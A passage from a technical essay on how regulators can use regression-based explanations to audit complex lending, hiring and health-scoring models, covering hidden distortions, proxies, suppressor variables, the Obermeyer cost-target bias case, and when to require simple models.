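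Suppose a company penalises the gap in average scores between men and women. Its target then differs from the hiring manager's by a multiple of g(x), the share of men among applicants with characteristics x. If gender is an input and the regression includes it, the two targets differ only along a variable chosen for the regression. Blattner and colleagues use this case to recover an earlier result by Kleinberg and co-authors, that the best policy is to set each group's average score and leave everything else to the agent.

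As with the three lending rules, the conclusion depends on being right about what the agent wants. It also fails if a lender has made a mistake in how it treats HELOCs.

Instead of relying on beliefs about the lender's motives, a regulator can restrict which models the lender may use. If the regulator allows only weighted sums of the chosen variables, the coefficients describe the model completely. Looser restrictions also work, as long as no two permitted models differ by an invisible distortion. But many natural restrictions are too loose. Suppose a model with ten yes-or-no inputs must be additive, so that each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. The model has eleven free numbers, and a regression on a constant and five of the inputs fixes six of them and leaves five open.

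Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion about explanations of single predictions. They take all models in a given class that assign the observed score to one case, then keep only those with the same explanation there. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning roughly that its members are less able to fit random noise. By this test, the gradient at one point, which describes how the score responds to small changes in each input, is uninformative if all one knows is that the model is differentiable. It becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, or if the developer vouches that the explanation also holds for nearby cases.

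A regression over a population is a different kind of explanation, and Günther and colleagues' measure of complexity does not carry over directly. But in both settings, what an explanation can establish depends heavily on what the principal already knows about the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, some popular explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

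Under covariate shift, an agent with unrestricted models delivers what the principal wants with or without the check.

A failed check is easier to interpret. Each model has only one set of coefficients, so if the coefficients differ from those of fᴾ, the model is not fᴾ. The split also gives a minimum for how far off it must be:

E[(f(x) − fᴾ(x))²] ≥ E[(x_S·(b − bᴾ))²].

Suppose the regulator expects an average score of 0.70 and a coefficient of 0.20 on x1, and the regression returns the right average but a coefficient of 0.28. The average squared difference between the expected model and the lender's model is then at least 0.08² × 0.25 = 0.0016, so their scores have a root-mean-square difference of at least 0.04. The mismatch does not show why the lender deviated, and some deviations are harmless. A passed check, however, does not limit how much the models can differ. For example, two models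 with identical coefficients had an average squared difference of 0.0084.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) state the negative half of this much more generally in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They claim that explanations computed after a model is built are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, meaning that the model judges members of different groups by the same criteria, but they only sketch a proof. The regression case supports their claim when the agent can use any function, because an invisible distortion can apply different criteria to different groups. The claim looks too strong for restricted classes of functions, since the coefficients of a model known to be linear in the chosen variables are its criteria. It also concerns how a model reaches its scores, and a regression that includes group membership can certify a gap in average scores.

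### Using fidelity to limit a hidden gap

The regulator can learn more if it also receives the report's fidelity (the share of variation it reproduces). Together with the standard deviation of the scores, fidelity determines the size of the residual:

sd(r) = sd(f) × √(1 − fidelity).

This does limit how far apart two models with the same coefficients can be. Their typical difference (again the square root of the average square) cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations of their residuals. In the running example, the regression has a fidelity of 83% for each model and each residual has a standard deviation of about 0.046, so the maximum is about 0.092. The lender's and regulator's models reach this maximum because their residuals are exact opposites.

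Fidelity also limits the gap between two groups. The bound below is an original calculation and not a result from Blattner and colleagues, though it multiplies the same two errors as the formula in *Long Story Short*. Let G be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the group's share of the population. The difference between the two average scores is

gap = Cov(f, G) / (p(1 − p)).

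f is the sum of its linear part and a residual, r. The linear part contributes a gap that the regulator can compute if it knows how group membership varies with the chosen variables. The residual contributes the unseen gap, Cov(r, G)/(p(1 − p)).

Now regress G on the chosen variables and let R²_g be the share of its variation that they explain. Since r is uncorrelated with the chosen variables, it can be correlated only with the part of G that they leave unexplained. The variance of this part is (1 − R²_g)p(1 − p). A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

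unseen gap ≤ sd(r) × √((1 − R²_g) / (p(1 − p))).

The bound applies to the size of the gap in either direction.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants, the chosen variables explain 10% of the variation in group membership, scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the report has 90% fidelity, meaning it reproduces 90% of the variation in scores. The residual then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √0.1 = 0.063, and the bound is 0.063 × √(0.9/0.16) = 0.15, so the report can hide a gap of up to 15 percentage points.

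Here is the same bound for other values, in percentage points, with p and the standard deviation of the scores unchanged.

| Fidelity | R²_g = 0.1 | R²_g = 0.5 | R²_g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.2 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 15.0 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 10.6 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The bound shrinks slowly because it depends on the square root of the unexplained share. With R²_g at 0.1, a regulator would need a fidelity of 99.6% to rule out a hidden gap of more than 3 points. The report is still useful, because a regulator who knew only the standard deviation of the scores could not rule out a gap of 50 points.

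The regulator's check might also require a minimum fidelity. An agent that minimises squared error would then shrink its preferred residual by a constant factor, just enough to meet the requirement, since this is the closest permitted choice. In the running example, a required fidelity of 95% would lower the lender's coefficient on HELOCs from 0.10 to 0.05 and the regulator's loss from 0.0084 to 0.0047. But the regulator wants a negative coefficient, and no fidelity requirement would produce one.

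The group gap reaches its bound only if the model's residual is an exact multiple of the part of group membership that the chosen variables don't explain. With the figures above, the model would add about 16.7 points to every group member's score, then add a weighted sum of the chosen variables to restore the original coefficients. This is possible only if the model's inputs determine group membership exactly and no score hits a limit such as 0 or 1.

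Often the model's inputs predict group membership only partly. Let R²_x be the share of the variation in group membership that all the inputs together can explain. The model cannot use information that is missing from its inputs, so replacing 1 − R²_g with R²_x − R²_g gives a tighter bound. If R²_x were 0.3 in the example with 90% fidelity, the largest hidden gap would be 7.1 points instead of 15.

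In the hiring case, suppose a manager scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on whether they have a college degree and whether they have a résumé gap, and the company sees only a regression on the degree. Half the applicants are women, and 40% of the women and 20% of the men have a résumé gap. Having a degree is unrelated to gender or résumé gaps. If the manager takes off 10 points for a gap, men score 2 points higher on average. If the manager instead adds 10 points for a gap and takes 6 points off every applicant's score to keep the overall average unchanged, women score 2 points higher. The regression has the same constant and coefficient in both cases. The first bound allows a hidden difference of 9.2 points. The tighter bound, which takes into account that résumé gaps explain less than 5% of the variation in gender, is exactly 2 points.

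To use either version, the regulator has to know who belongs to the group, or at least how membership relates to the chosen variables. Sometimes it has only an estimated probability of membership for each person. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that, in that case, the true gap lies between two easily computed estimates if two covariances have the same sign. The first is between scores and estimated probability among people of the same true group. The second is between scores and true membership among people with the same estimated probability, and it resembles the covariance behind the unseen gap. Both depend on the agent's model, so the regulator would need some data on true membership to check their signs.

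## Distortions the report cannot show, and false alarms

Distortions the report cannot show take several forms, and each needs a different check. Every check requires more than the coefficients, usually the model's scores for individual cases. A regulator who can run the model, even without understanding it, is therefore much better placed than one who sees only the report.

### Inputs outside the regression

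A regression on past defaults did not reveal the lender's treatment of HELOCs because HELOCs and past defaults were independent. If they had been correlated, part of the HELOC effect would have shown up in the coefficient on past defaults, and only the rest would have stayed hidden. The same holds for any input the regression leaves out.

This matters most when the regulator is worried about discrimination. A model can treat groups differently without using group membership, because other inputs can act as *proxies* for it, as neighbourhood often does for race. Many weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a group, and the lender's data contain fifty yes-or-no items, each true of 60% of the group's members and 40% of everyone else. The items are independent within each group and uncorrelated with the variables in the regression. A single item explains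 only 4% of the variation in group membership, but a count of how many items are true explains 68%. If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.05, the groups' average scores differ by 2 points when the residual depends on one item and by 8.2 points when it depends on the count.

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) demonstrated the effect using data on Boston mortgage applications. They simulated defaults so that race had no direct effect, then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers with about fifty characteristics each. Removing race from the inputs barely changed the differences in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the differences shrank but did not disappear. The simulated lender had no hidden aim, and the results do not show how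 large such gaps are in real lending.

The check is to compare average scores between groups, which requires data on group membership. American lenders outside the mortgage market often do not collect data on race. Gillis and Spiess therefore propose a "discrimination stress test", in which the regulator runs the lender's rule on its own population data, which include race.

The regulator must also decide which characteristics to hold fixed when it compares applicants. Under American law, the question is whether "similarly situated" people were treated alike, but as Gillis and Spiess point out, the law gives little guidance on what makes people similar. The more characteristics the regulator holds fixed, the less likely it is to find a disparity, and if it holds fixed everything the model uses, it will never find one.

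### Interactions and curvature

Putting a variable into the regression does not settle how the model uses it. Its effect may depend on another variable, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Take the running example again, with x1 for a clean repayment record and x2 for a HELOC, and suppose the regulator now regresses the scores on both. Let the lender's model contain the extra term

0.4(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.3).

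Applicants with a HELOC gain 0.14 if their record is clean and lose 0.14 if they have a past default. Applicants without a HELOC lose 0.06 if their record is clean and gain 0.06 if they have a past default. The gains and losses cancel out among applicants with a HELOC, those without one, those with a clean record, and those with a past default, so all three coefficients stay the same.

The average square of this term is 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0084, which equals the regulator's loss from the original disagreement about HELOCs, when the regression used only past defaults. Adding HELOCs to the regression removes that loss, but not the equal loss from an interaction.

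To find the interaction, the regulator can compare average scores in the four cells or add the product x1·x2 to the regression. With more inputs, it can't do this for every combination. Ten variables form 45 pairs, while 500 form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples. The regulator therefore needs some idea of which combinations would matter to it.

A model can also respond nonlinearly to a single variable. Suppose a quarter of applicants have low debts, half have medium debts and a quarter have high debts, and the regression codes these levels as 0, 1 and 2. Adding 0.08 to the scores of applicants with low or high debts and subtracting 0.08 from everyone else's leaves the regression's constant and slope unchanged. Yet a regulator worried about a recession would object to the higher scores for heavily indebted applicants. Average scores for each level of debt would reveal the change.

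Broad bands can still hide distortions at the extremes. If debts are spread evenly over their range and the regression uses the exact amount, the most indebted 1% of applicants could score about 0.29 too high without any change in the report, and nobody else's score would have to move by more than 0.012. A regulator who cares about the largest debts should give them their own band.

### Rare cases and missing cases

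A distortion that affects very few cases can escape notice even if nothing offsets it. Adding 0.5 to the scores of 0.1% of applicants raises the overall average by 0.0005. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 10,000 cases has a sampling error of 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, four times as large. The distortion would change a report on the whole population, but a regulator with a sample of 10,000 could not tell the change from chance.

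The regulator has to tolerate some sampling error, or it would reject honestly built models. But a tolerance of two standard errors, 0.004, is as large as the effect of adding 0.5 to the scores of 0.8% of applicants.

The regulator needs far less data if it knows which applicants to look at than if it has to search for an affected region. A sample of 10,000 would include about ten of the affected 0.1%. Their average score would have a sampling error of roughly 0.06, so a shift of 0.5 would stand out.

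Cases missing from the reference data, the data used for the regression, have no influence on the report. Suppose a lender's reference data contain only existing customers, all with at least two years of credit history. The model could score first-time borrowers at 0.30 where the regulator would want 0.70, and neither the coefficients nor the fidelity would change. If first-time borrowers later made up 20% of applicants, the average score would be 0.08 below what the regulator wanted. A developer could cause this unintentionally, since a model has to extrapolate to kinds of borrower missing from its training data.

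The remedy is to run the model on cases that the regulator chooses. Gillis and Spiess found in a simulation that the same prediction rule gave similar distributions of risk across racial groups in the more rural areas around Boston, but quite different ones in the more urban Suffolk County. They recommend testing every lender on the same population, so that differences in the results come from the lenders' rules rather than their customers.

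They also recommend keeping the test population confidential, because a lender that knew it could reduce disparities only for those cases. The Federal Reserve similarly keeps many details of its bank stress tests secret and changes them from time to time. But secrecy won't help if the test population also lacks first-time borrowers. A test on hypothetical applicants cannot show whom a lender actually served, so a regulator investigating whether a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods needs other data.

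### Right averages with wrong consequences

A correct average may be enough if the consequences of a score are proportional to the score, but often they aren't. Suppose half of a bank's loans have a true default probability of 1% and the other half 5%, but the bank's model gives them scores of 0.4% and 5.6%. The average is 3% either way. If the regression has only a constant, or if every category it distinguishes contains equal numbers of both kinds of loan, the report is the same for these scores as it would be for the true probabilities.

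Suppose, as a simplification, that the capital requirement is proportional to the square root of the default probability. The requirement then rises most steeply with default probability for safe loans, as it did for the German banks. The bank needs about 7% less capital with its own figures than with the true ones.

A supervisor can detect this by sorting loans into bands of predicted risk and comparing predicted and actual default rates within each band. Behn and colleagues did this with the German loans, which they divided into quarters. Comparing the model with a benchmark model could also work if the supervisor compares them loan by loan. In this example, the average difference from the true probabilities is zero, but the average size of the difference is 0.6 percentage points.

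Decisions with a cut-off can diverge far more. The lender in the earlier example approves every applicant who scores at least 0.60. One model gives everybody in one category 0.61, so all of them get loans. Another gives 90% of them 0.59 and the rest 0.79, so the average is still 0.61 but only 10% get loans. If the regression includes a yes-or-no variable for that category, its coefficient is the same for both models. Similarly, a company that compared only the average scores of men and women could miss a gap of 90 percentage points in interview offers.

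The remedy is again to regress the decisions. To do this, the regulator has to know the cut-off, and should repeat the check if the lender changes the cut-off, because approvals can then change while every score stays the same.

### A faithful report on a model with the wrong target

Because the regression uses only the model's scores, a report can be accurate even if the developer trained the model to predict the wrong outcome.

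*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a case of this in American health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling the patient. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

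The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

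Adding race to a regression of the scores would have given little sign of the problem. The average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th, so the coefficient would have been small and slightly in Black patients' favour. The problem appears only when one compares the scores with the patients' health, since Black patients had 1.90 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 1.20. A hospital that knew what coefficients to expect from a model of medical need could have noticed the mismatch, but to work them out it would have needed the same health data that reveal the problem directly.

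Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Comparing the models' accuracy would have given less warning, because each model also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. The largest difference was in predicting costs, where the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic conditions model.

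Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same pool would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of costs as the target reasonable, since the programme aims partly to reduce spending, and they note that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies build similar algorithms. They do not claim that the manufacturer acted strategically. Still, a developer with an interest in keeping spending down could choose the same target, and the report would look the same.

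To check the target, the principal has to take cases with the same score and compare the outcome it cares about across groups. This can be hard when the outcome, like health, has no single measure. The researchers used laboratory results, blood pressure readings and counts of conditions, and found that on all of these measures Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

### When a suspicious coefficient is harmless

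The opposite mistake is to see misalignment where there is none. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model still has to take age into account.

As a made-up example, suppose normal blood pressure is 120 for younger patients and 140 for older ones. The risk of disease is 5% for patients at the normal level for their age and 15% for patients 20 units above it. The four kinds of patient are equally common, and the model gives each of them the correct risk.

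| Patient | Blood pressure | Excess over normal | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 120 | 0 | 5% |
| Younger | 140 | 20 | 15% |
| Older | 140 | 0 | 5% |
| Older | 160 | 20 | 15% |

A regression can make correct scores look discriminatory. An insurer that suspects age discrimination regresses the scores on blood pressure and a yes-or-no variable for being older, and finds a coefficient of −10 percentage points on being older. At a blood pressure of 140, younger patients score 15% and older patients 5%. These scores are correct, and the average score and average risk are both 10% in each age group. Age is a *suppressor variable* here, meaning that it is unrelated to the disease but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from blood pressure.

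Leaving age out of the regression creates another false alarm. Each unit of blood pressure adds 0.5 points to the score in a regression on blood pressure and age, but only 0.25 points in a regression on blood pressure alone. Older patients have higher blood pressure and score lower than younger patients with the same blood pressure, so when age is left out, the coefficient on blood pressure includes part of the effect of age, which economists call *omitted-variable bias*. An insurer that expected 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the developer had given blood pressure too little weight.

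Banning age from the model would make matters worse. The best model that uses only blood pressure gives scores of 5%, 10% and 15% at the three levels. Younger patients then get an average score of 7.5% and older patients 12.5%, although their risks are equal. A regression on blood pressure alone gives the same report for this model as for the correct one.

Gillis and Spiess describe a similar problem in lending. Credit scores may undervalue loans from finance companies, which minority borrowers may use more often. A model that includes race could correct for this by relying less on the credit score for those borrowers. But American rules forbid creditors to consider race when they assess creditworthiness. So whether a coefficient on a protected characteristic is a false alarm depends on whether the principal cares about differences in scores or is enforcing a ban on the input.

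Suppressor effects can be large. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the best linear model for a case with one informative input and one suppressor. The weight on the suppressor, relative to the weight on the informative input, is

−c·s1/s2,

where s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs and c is the correlation between the two noises. If c is 0.8 and s1 is twice s2, the ratio is −1.6, so the input that predicts nothing by itself gets the larger weight.

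A popular way to check whether an input matters is to shuffle its values among the cases and see whether predictions get worse. Wilming and colleagues show that shuffling a suppressor does make predictions worse, because the model can no longer remove the irrelevant variation, so this check produces the same false alarm.

Looking at how the scores vary with each input separately does help. Haufe and colleagues call this the Pattern approach. In the blood-pressure example, a regression of the scores on age alone gives a coefficient of zero, and the insurer can run this regression alongside the one with both variables. The zero is reassuring here only because the disease is unrelated to age. If older patients really had a higher risk, a coefficient of zero would be suspicious. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how the variables in the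 data are related.

Some false alarms come from the data rather than the choice of regression. Gillis and Spiess fitted a lasso, a method that selects a subset of the available variables, to ten random samples from the same simulated population. The selected variables varied considerably between samples, although each racial group's distribution of predictions was similar in the three samples they compared. An honest lender that retrains its model on new data may therefore get quite a different list of variables.

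The coefficients depend on the population, so a change in the population can also cause a false alarm. If the hospital in the blood-pressure example treated only younger patients, a regression on blood pressure alone would give a coefficient of 0.5 points instead of 0.25. Before asking a developer to explain a change from last year's report, the principal should run last year's model and this year's on the same cases.

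## Choosing the variables of the explainer, or requiring a simple model

In the running example, the regulator's regression used past defaults and missed the dispute about HELOCs. The regulator could choose other variables, or it could allow only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues compare these policies in two theorems. Both assume that the lender minimises squared error and that the regulator wants to minimise the average squared difference between the model and its own target fᴾ.

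### When to allow a complex model

Write S1 for the variables that a simple model may use and S2 for the variables in the explainer. Both include a constant.

Suppose first that the lender may use only weighted sums of x_S1. The regulator can read such a model completely and dictate every weight. It will choose the weighted sum closest to its own target, which leaves a loss of

min over c of E[(fᴾ(x) − x_S1·c)²].

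Now suppose that the lender may use any function, as long as a regression on x_S2 returns the coefficients the regulator demands. The lender then keeps its preferred residual, so it delivers fᴬ(x) − x_S2·c, where c is the difference between the coefficients it would have chosen and the ones it has to meet. The regulator controls c, and its smallest possible loss is

min over c of E[(fᴬ(x) − fᴾ(x) − x_S2·c)²].

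Theorem 1 compares these two numbers. The regulator should allow the complex model if the second number is smaller, that is, if the explainer's variables describe the disagreement fᴬ − fᴾ better than the simple model's variables describe the regulator's own target.

In the running example, let both policies use only x1, which records whether the applicant has a clean repayment history. The complex model then contains the whole disagreement about HELOCs, so its loss is 0.0084, as before. The simple model omits the HELOC effect of −0.10 that the regulator wanted, but its loss is only 0.10² × 0.21 = 0.0021. The regulator should therefore insist on the simple model.

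If S1 and S2 are the same, the condition has a simpler form. Let rᴬ and rᴾ be the residuals of the two targets. The complex model is better for the regulator when E[(rᴬ − rᴾ)²] < E[(rᴾ)²], and multiplying out the square gives

E[rᴬ rᴾ] > ½ E[(rᴬ)²].

So a regression of the regulator's residual on the lender's must have a slope above one half. For every point the lender's residual adds to a score, the regulator must want to add more than half a point on average. In the running example, the slope is −1.

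Suppose both parties also want the term −0.4(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.3), because it helps to predict repayment in both good and bad years. The simple model must also omit this term, so its loss rises to 0.0105. The complex model's loss stays at 0.0084, because the parties agree about the new term. The slope is now 0.6, and the regulator should allow the complex model. The lender also prefers the complex model, because the regulator demands the same coefficients under both policies when the variables are the same, and only the complex model lets the lender keep its residual.

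Under covariate shift, however, an agent that can use any function already delivers what the principal wants, as long as every kind of case in the principal's population also occurs in the agent's. A simple model can match this only if the best prediction f* is simple.

Requiring a simple model can even create a conflict between the vendor and the hospital. Suppose patients with high blood pressure have a 10% risk of a disease if they have no heart condition and a 30% risk if they have one. Half of the vendor's high-blood-pressure patients have a heart condition, but only a fifth of the hospital's do. A model that uses both inputs gives risks of 10% and 30%, which suits both parties. If the model can't use heart conditions, the vendor will have it give all these patients its own average of 20%, while the hospital would want 14%. Both averages are wrong for every patient, since each patient's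 risk is either 10% or 30%.

This part of Theorem 1 also assumes plenty of data. If only 50 of the vendor's patients are over 85 and a fifth of them have the disease, the estimated risk for that age group has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The vendor may not mind this imprecision, but a hospital with many very old patients would.

### Which variables to put in the report

The regulator's loss with a complex model is the part of the disagreement that the explainer's variables cannot reproduce. It follows directly that the best variables are the ones that minimize this part (Theorem 2).

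Blattner and colleagues call an explainer with these variables a *targeted explainer*. An *agnostic explainer* uses the variables that best summarise the lender's model, as many standard explanation tools aim to do. In the running example, the agnostic explainer uses x1, which accounts for 0.0100 of the 0.0121 variance in the lender's preferred scores. The targeted explainer uses x2, the only variable the parties disagree about.

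The table shows each party's average squared distance from its own target, in the version without the interaction.

| Policy | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no check | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Complex model, report on x1 (agnostic) | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Simple model on x1 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| Simple model on x2 | 0.0100 | 0.0184 |
| Complex model, report on x2 (targeted) | 0 | 0.0084 |

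The agnostic report has a fidelity of 83% but does not help the regulator, while the targeted report removes the disagreement completely with a fidelity of only 17%. A regulator that ranked explanation tools by fidelity would therefore choose the agnostic report.

But the lender would prefer the simple model on x1 to the complex model with the targeted report. Both theorems concern only the regulator's loss, so a policy that is best by that measure can still be worse for the lender than a simple model.

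The two explainers choose the same variables when the disagreement is proportional to the lender's own model. For example, if the lender exaggerated every difference between applicants by 20%, the variables that best summarised its scores would also best summarise the exaggeration.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies a similar principle to language models, judging explanations by how well they support decisions. In one case, an auditor must decide whether to flag a model that someone may have trained with a bias towards toxic text. The auditor sees the prompt, the model's output and an explanation from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into recognisable patterns. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so an explanation that describes most of the model's behaviour has no value if it does not help the auditor tell whether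 the model was trained with the bias.

### Gaps between groups

The company that penalises the gap between men's and women's average scores fits the same framework. Let p be the share of men among all applicants and g(x) the share among applicants with characteristics x. The penalty is λ times the gap, so the company's loss for applicants with characteristics x is

(f(x) − f*(x))² + λ f(x)(g(x) − p) / (p(1 − p)).

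Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives the ideal score from the earlier hiring example,

fᴾ(x) = f*(x) − k(g(x) − p), where k = λ / (2p(1 − p)).

So the company and the hiring manager disagree by k(g(x) − p), and Theorem 1 becomes a comparison between the explainer's error in describing g(x) and the simple model's error in describing fᴾ(x):

k² · min E[(g(x) − x_S2·c)²] < min E[(fᴾ(x) − x_S1·c)²].

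This is Proposition 2 from Blattner and colleagues, corrected to use k² where they print k. Changing the units shows the square is needed. The correction can also change the company's decision. On a scale from 0 to 100, let λ be 2 and p be 0.5, so that k is 4. Suppose the explainer's error in describing g(x) is 0.05, and the simple model's error is 0.5 squared points. With k², the left side is 0.8 and the company should require the simple model, whereas with k it is 0.2 and the company should allow the complex one.

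Rescaling the same scores to run from 0 to 1 changes λ to 0.02, k to 0.04, and the simple model's error to 0.00005. With k², the left side is 0.00008, so the recommendation is still the simple model. With k, the left side is 0.002, and the recommendation switches from the complex model to the simple one, even though a change of units can't change which policy is better.

The slip does not affect the choice of variables, because a constant factor does not change the ranking of explainers. By Corollary 1, the best explainer uses the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict job performance poorly. The company can regress actual membership on the candidate variables without first estimating g(x), because the difference between membership and g(x) is noise that no choice of inputs can reduce.

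Squaring the penalty on the gap doesn't change the choice of variables under the other assumptions made by Blattner and colleagues, although they suggest it might favour variables related to both membership and the outcome. To narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy, the company adjusts scores in proportion to the part of g(x) that the chosen variables can reproduce. The more of g(x) they reproduce, the less accuracy the company loses for each point it takes off the gap, however it weighs accuracy against the gap.

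### What the regulator has to know

Both theorems assume that the regulator knows the distribution of the data, but it needs only the coefficients of its target. These are often easy to get without building a complex model of its own. If fᴾ is the best prediction of some outcome, regressing the outcome on the chosen variables gives the same coefficients as regressing fᴾ on them, because the prediction error averages zero for every kind of applicant.

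A regulator worried about recessions could therefore regress actual repayment in the last recession on HELOCs. With 2,000 loans and a similar mix of applicants, sampling error in the constant and the coefficient would add about 0.0002 to its expected loss. A more serious problem is that the next recession may not resemble the last. An error of e in the demanded HELOC coefficient adds 0.21e² to the expected loss. The targeted report is still better than no check as long as the error is below 0.20, the size of the original disagreement. It is better than a simple model with the correct weight on x1 only if the error is below 0.10.

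The regulator also can't insist on exact coefficients if it sees only a sample of scores, but allowing a small range does little harm. If it accepts any HELOC coefficient within 0.03 of −0.10, the lender will choose −0.07, and the regulator will lose about 0.0002. A range can even help when the lender knows more about borrowers than the regulator does, which is the usual reason for allowing discretion in the delegation problem.

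The assumption of squared loss is harder to drop. Under squared loss, a lender forced to change one part of its model has no reason to adjust the rest. The lender that cared only about approvals did adjust the rest, and the theorems do not cover that case. If the regulator checked approvals instead of scores, Blattner and colleagues would expect the disadvantage of requiring a simple model to depend on applicants close to the cut-off.

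In slides from 2021, Blattner and colleagues give some evidence for a different loss function. They trained neural networks to predict credit-card default from 50 credit variables. The lender minimised log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, and the regulator added a squared penalty on the gap between groups in average log-odds of default. The gap was 0.935 in the lender's model and 0.450 in the regulator's. When the lender had to match the regulator's coefficients on the ten variables that best predicted default, the gap fell to 0.535. With the ten that best predicted group membership, it fell to 0.457, though log loss was slightly higher (0.351 against 0.343).

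The same experiment gives a less clear result for simple models. A logistic regression on 20 variables, built to the regulator's wishes, had a gap of only 0.331 and a log loss of 0.361. Given those figures, the regulator would prefer the neural network with the targeted report only if the regulator's penalty weight were below about 0.10. The slides do not give this weight.

### When the disagreement is uncertain

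The most important assumption is that the regulator knows where it and the lender disagree. Research on what to show an overseer or decision-maker often leaves this question out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, studies which features of a case a designer should point out to a human decision-maker, but it assumes that they share the same aims and leaves different aims and beliefs as an extension.

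The regulator needs to know where it disagrees with the lender only to choose the variables. It should demand the coefficients of its own target, whatever the lender wants. So a wrong guess makes the check useless but does no harm. If the regulator expects a dispute about past defaults and the real one is about HELOCs, its loss is 0.0084, the same as with no check.

Blattner and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to a regulator that has only a belief about the data. The regulator should choose the variables that leave the least unexplained disagreement on average over that belief. Their explainer uses existing input variables, but a regulator could ask for other summaries, such as the average score of some group or the coefficient on an index of several variables. If the regulator may ask for any k linear summaries of the model, the best ones are the leading *principal components* of the differences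 it suspects. The paper does not contain this last result, but it follows in a few steps.

1. Each summary is a weighted average E[w(x)f(x)] for some weights w(x). The regulator demands the values that its own target would give.
2. The lender delivers the model closest to fᴬ that has these values. This model is fᴬ minus a weighted sum of the k weight functions.
3. What remains between the delivered model and fᴾ is the part of the disagreement that no weighted sum of those functions can reproduce.
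4. The regulator therefore wants the k functions whose weighted sums come closest, on average, to the disagreements it suspects. The leading principal components are by definition the functions that do this, provided that one computes them without first subtracting the average disagreement.

Suppose the regulator suspects that the lender gives too much weight to two uncorrelated variables, HELOC use and card use, but doesn't know which excess is larger. Each variable is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal probability, the excess weights are 0.08 on HELOC use and 0.04 on card use, or the other way round. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.08² + 0.04² = 0.0080. A report on either variable alone reduces the expected loss to 0.0040. The first principal component is the sum of the two variables, and a report on that sum reduces the loss to 0.0008, whichever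 variable has the larger excess.

The method works well here because the two suspicions are similar. If the regulator has 20 suspicions about unrelated aspects of the model, all equally likely and of the same size, five summaries leave three quarters of the expected loss.

A weighted average can also put all its weight on one kind of applicant. Gillis and colleagues describe an explainer as a test of a model on a few columns of the data (variables) and a stress test as a test on a few rows (individual cases). A stress test may be the better choice if the parties disagree about a few kinds of case that would take many variables to describe.

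### The case for simple models

Some regulators cannot list their suspicions. Suppose the lender's target could differ from the regulator's by any function whose average square is at most s². Whatever summaries the regulator chooses, they will miss some disagreement of that size, so the worst-case loss is s². The regulator should therefore require a simple model whenever doing so raises the loss by less than s². In the running example, it raises the loss by 0.0021, so requiring a simple model is the safer policy if the hidden disagreement could have a root-mean-square size above about 0.046.

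This is a better argument for simple models than the general appeal of transparency. The weights of a simple model show how it treats every applicant, regardless of the lender's intentions or mistakes, while a passed check on a complex model does not. Blattner and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's (2019) call to reduce model complexity, and their theorem supports it wherever a simpler model loses little accuracy.

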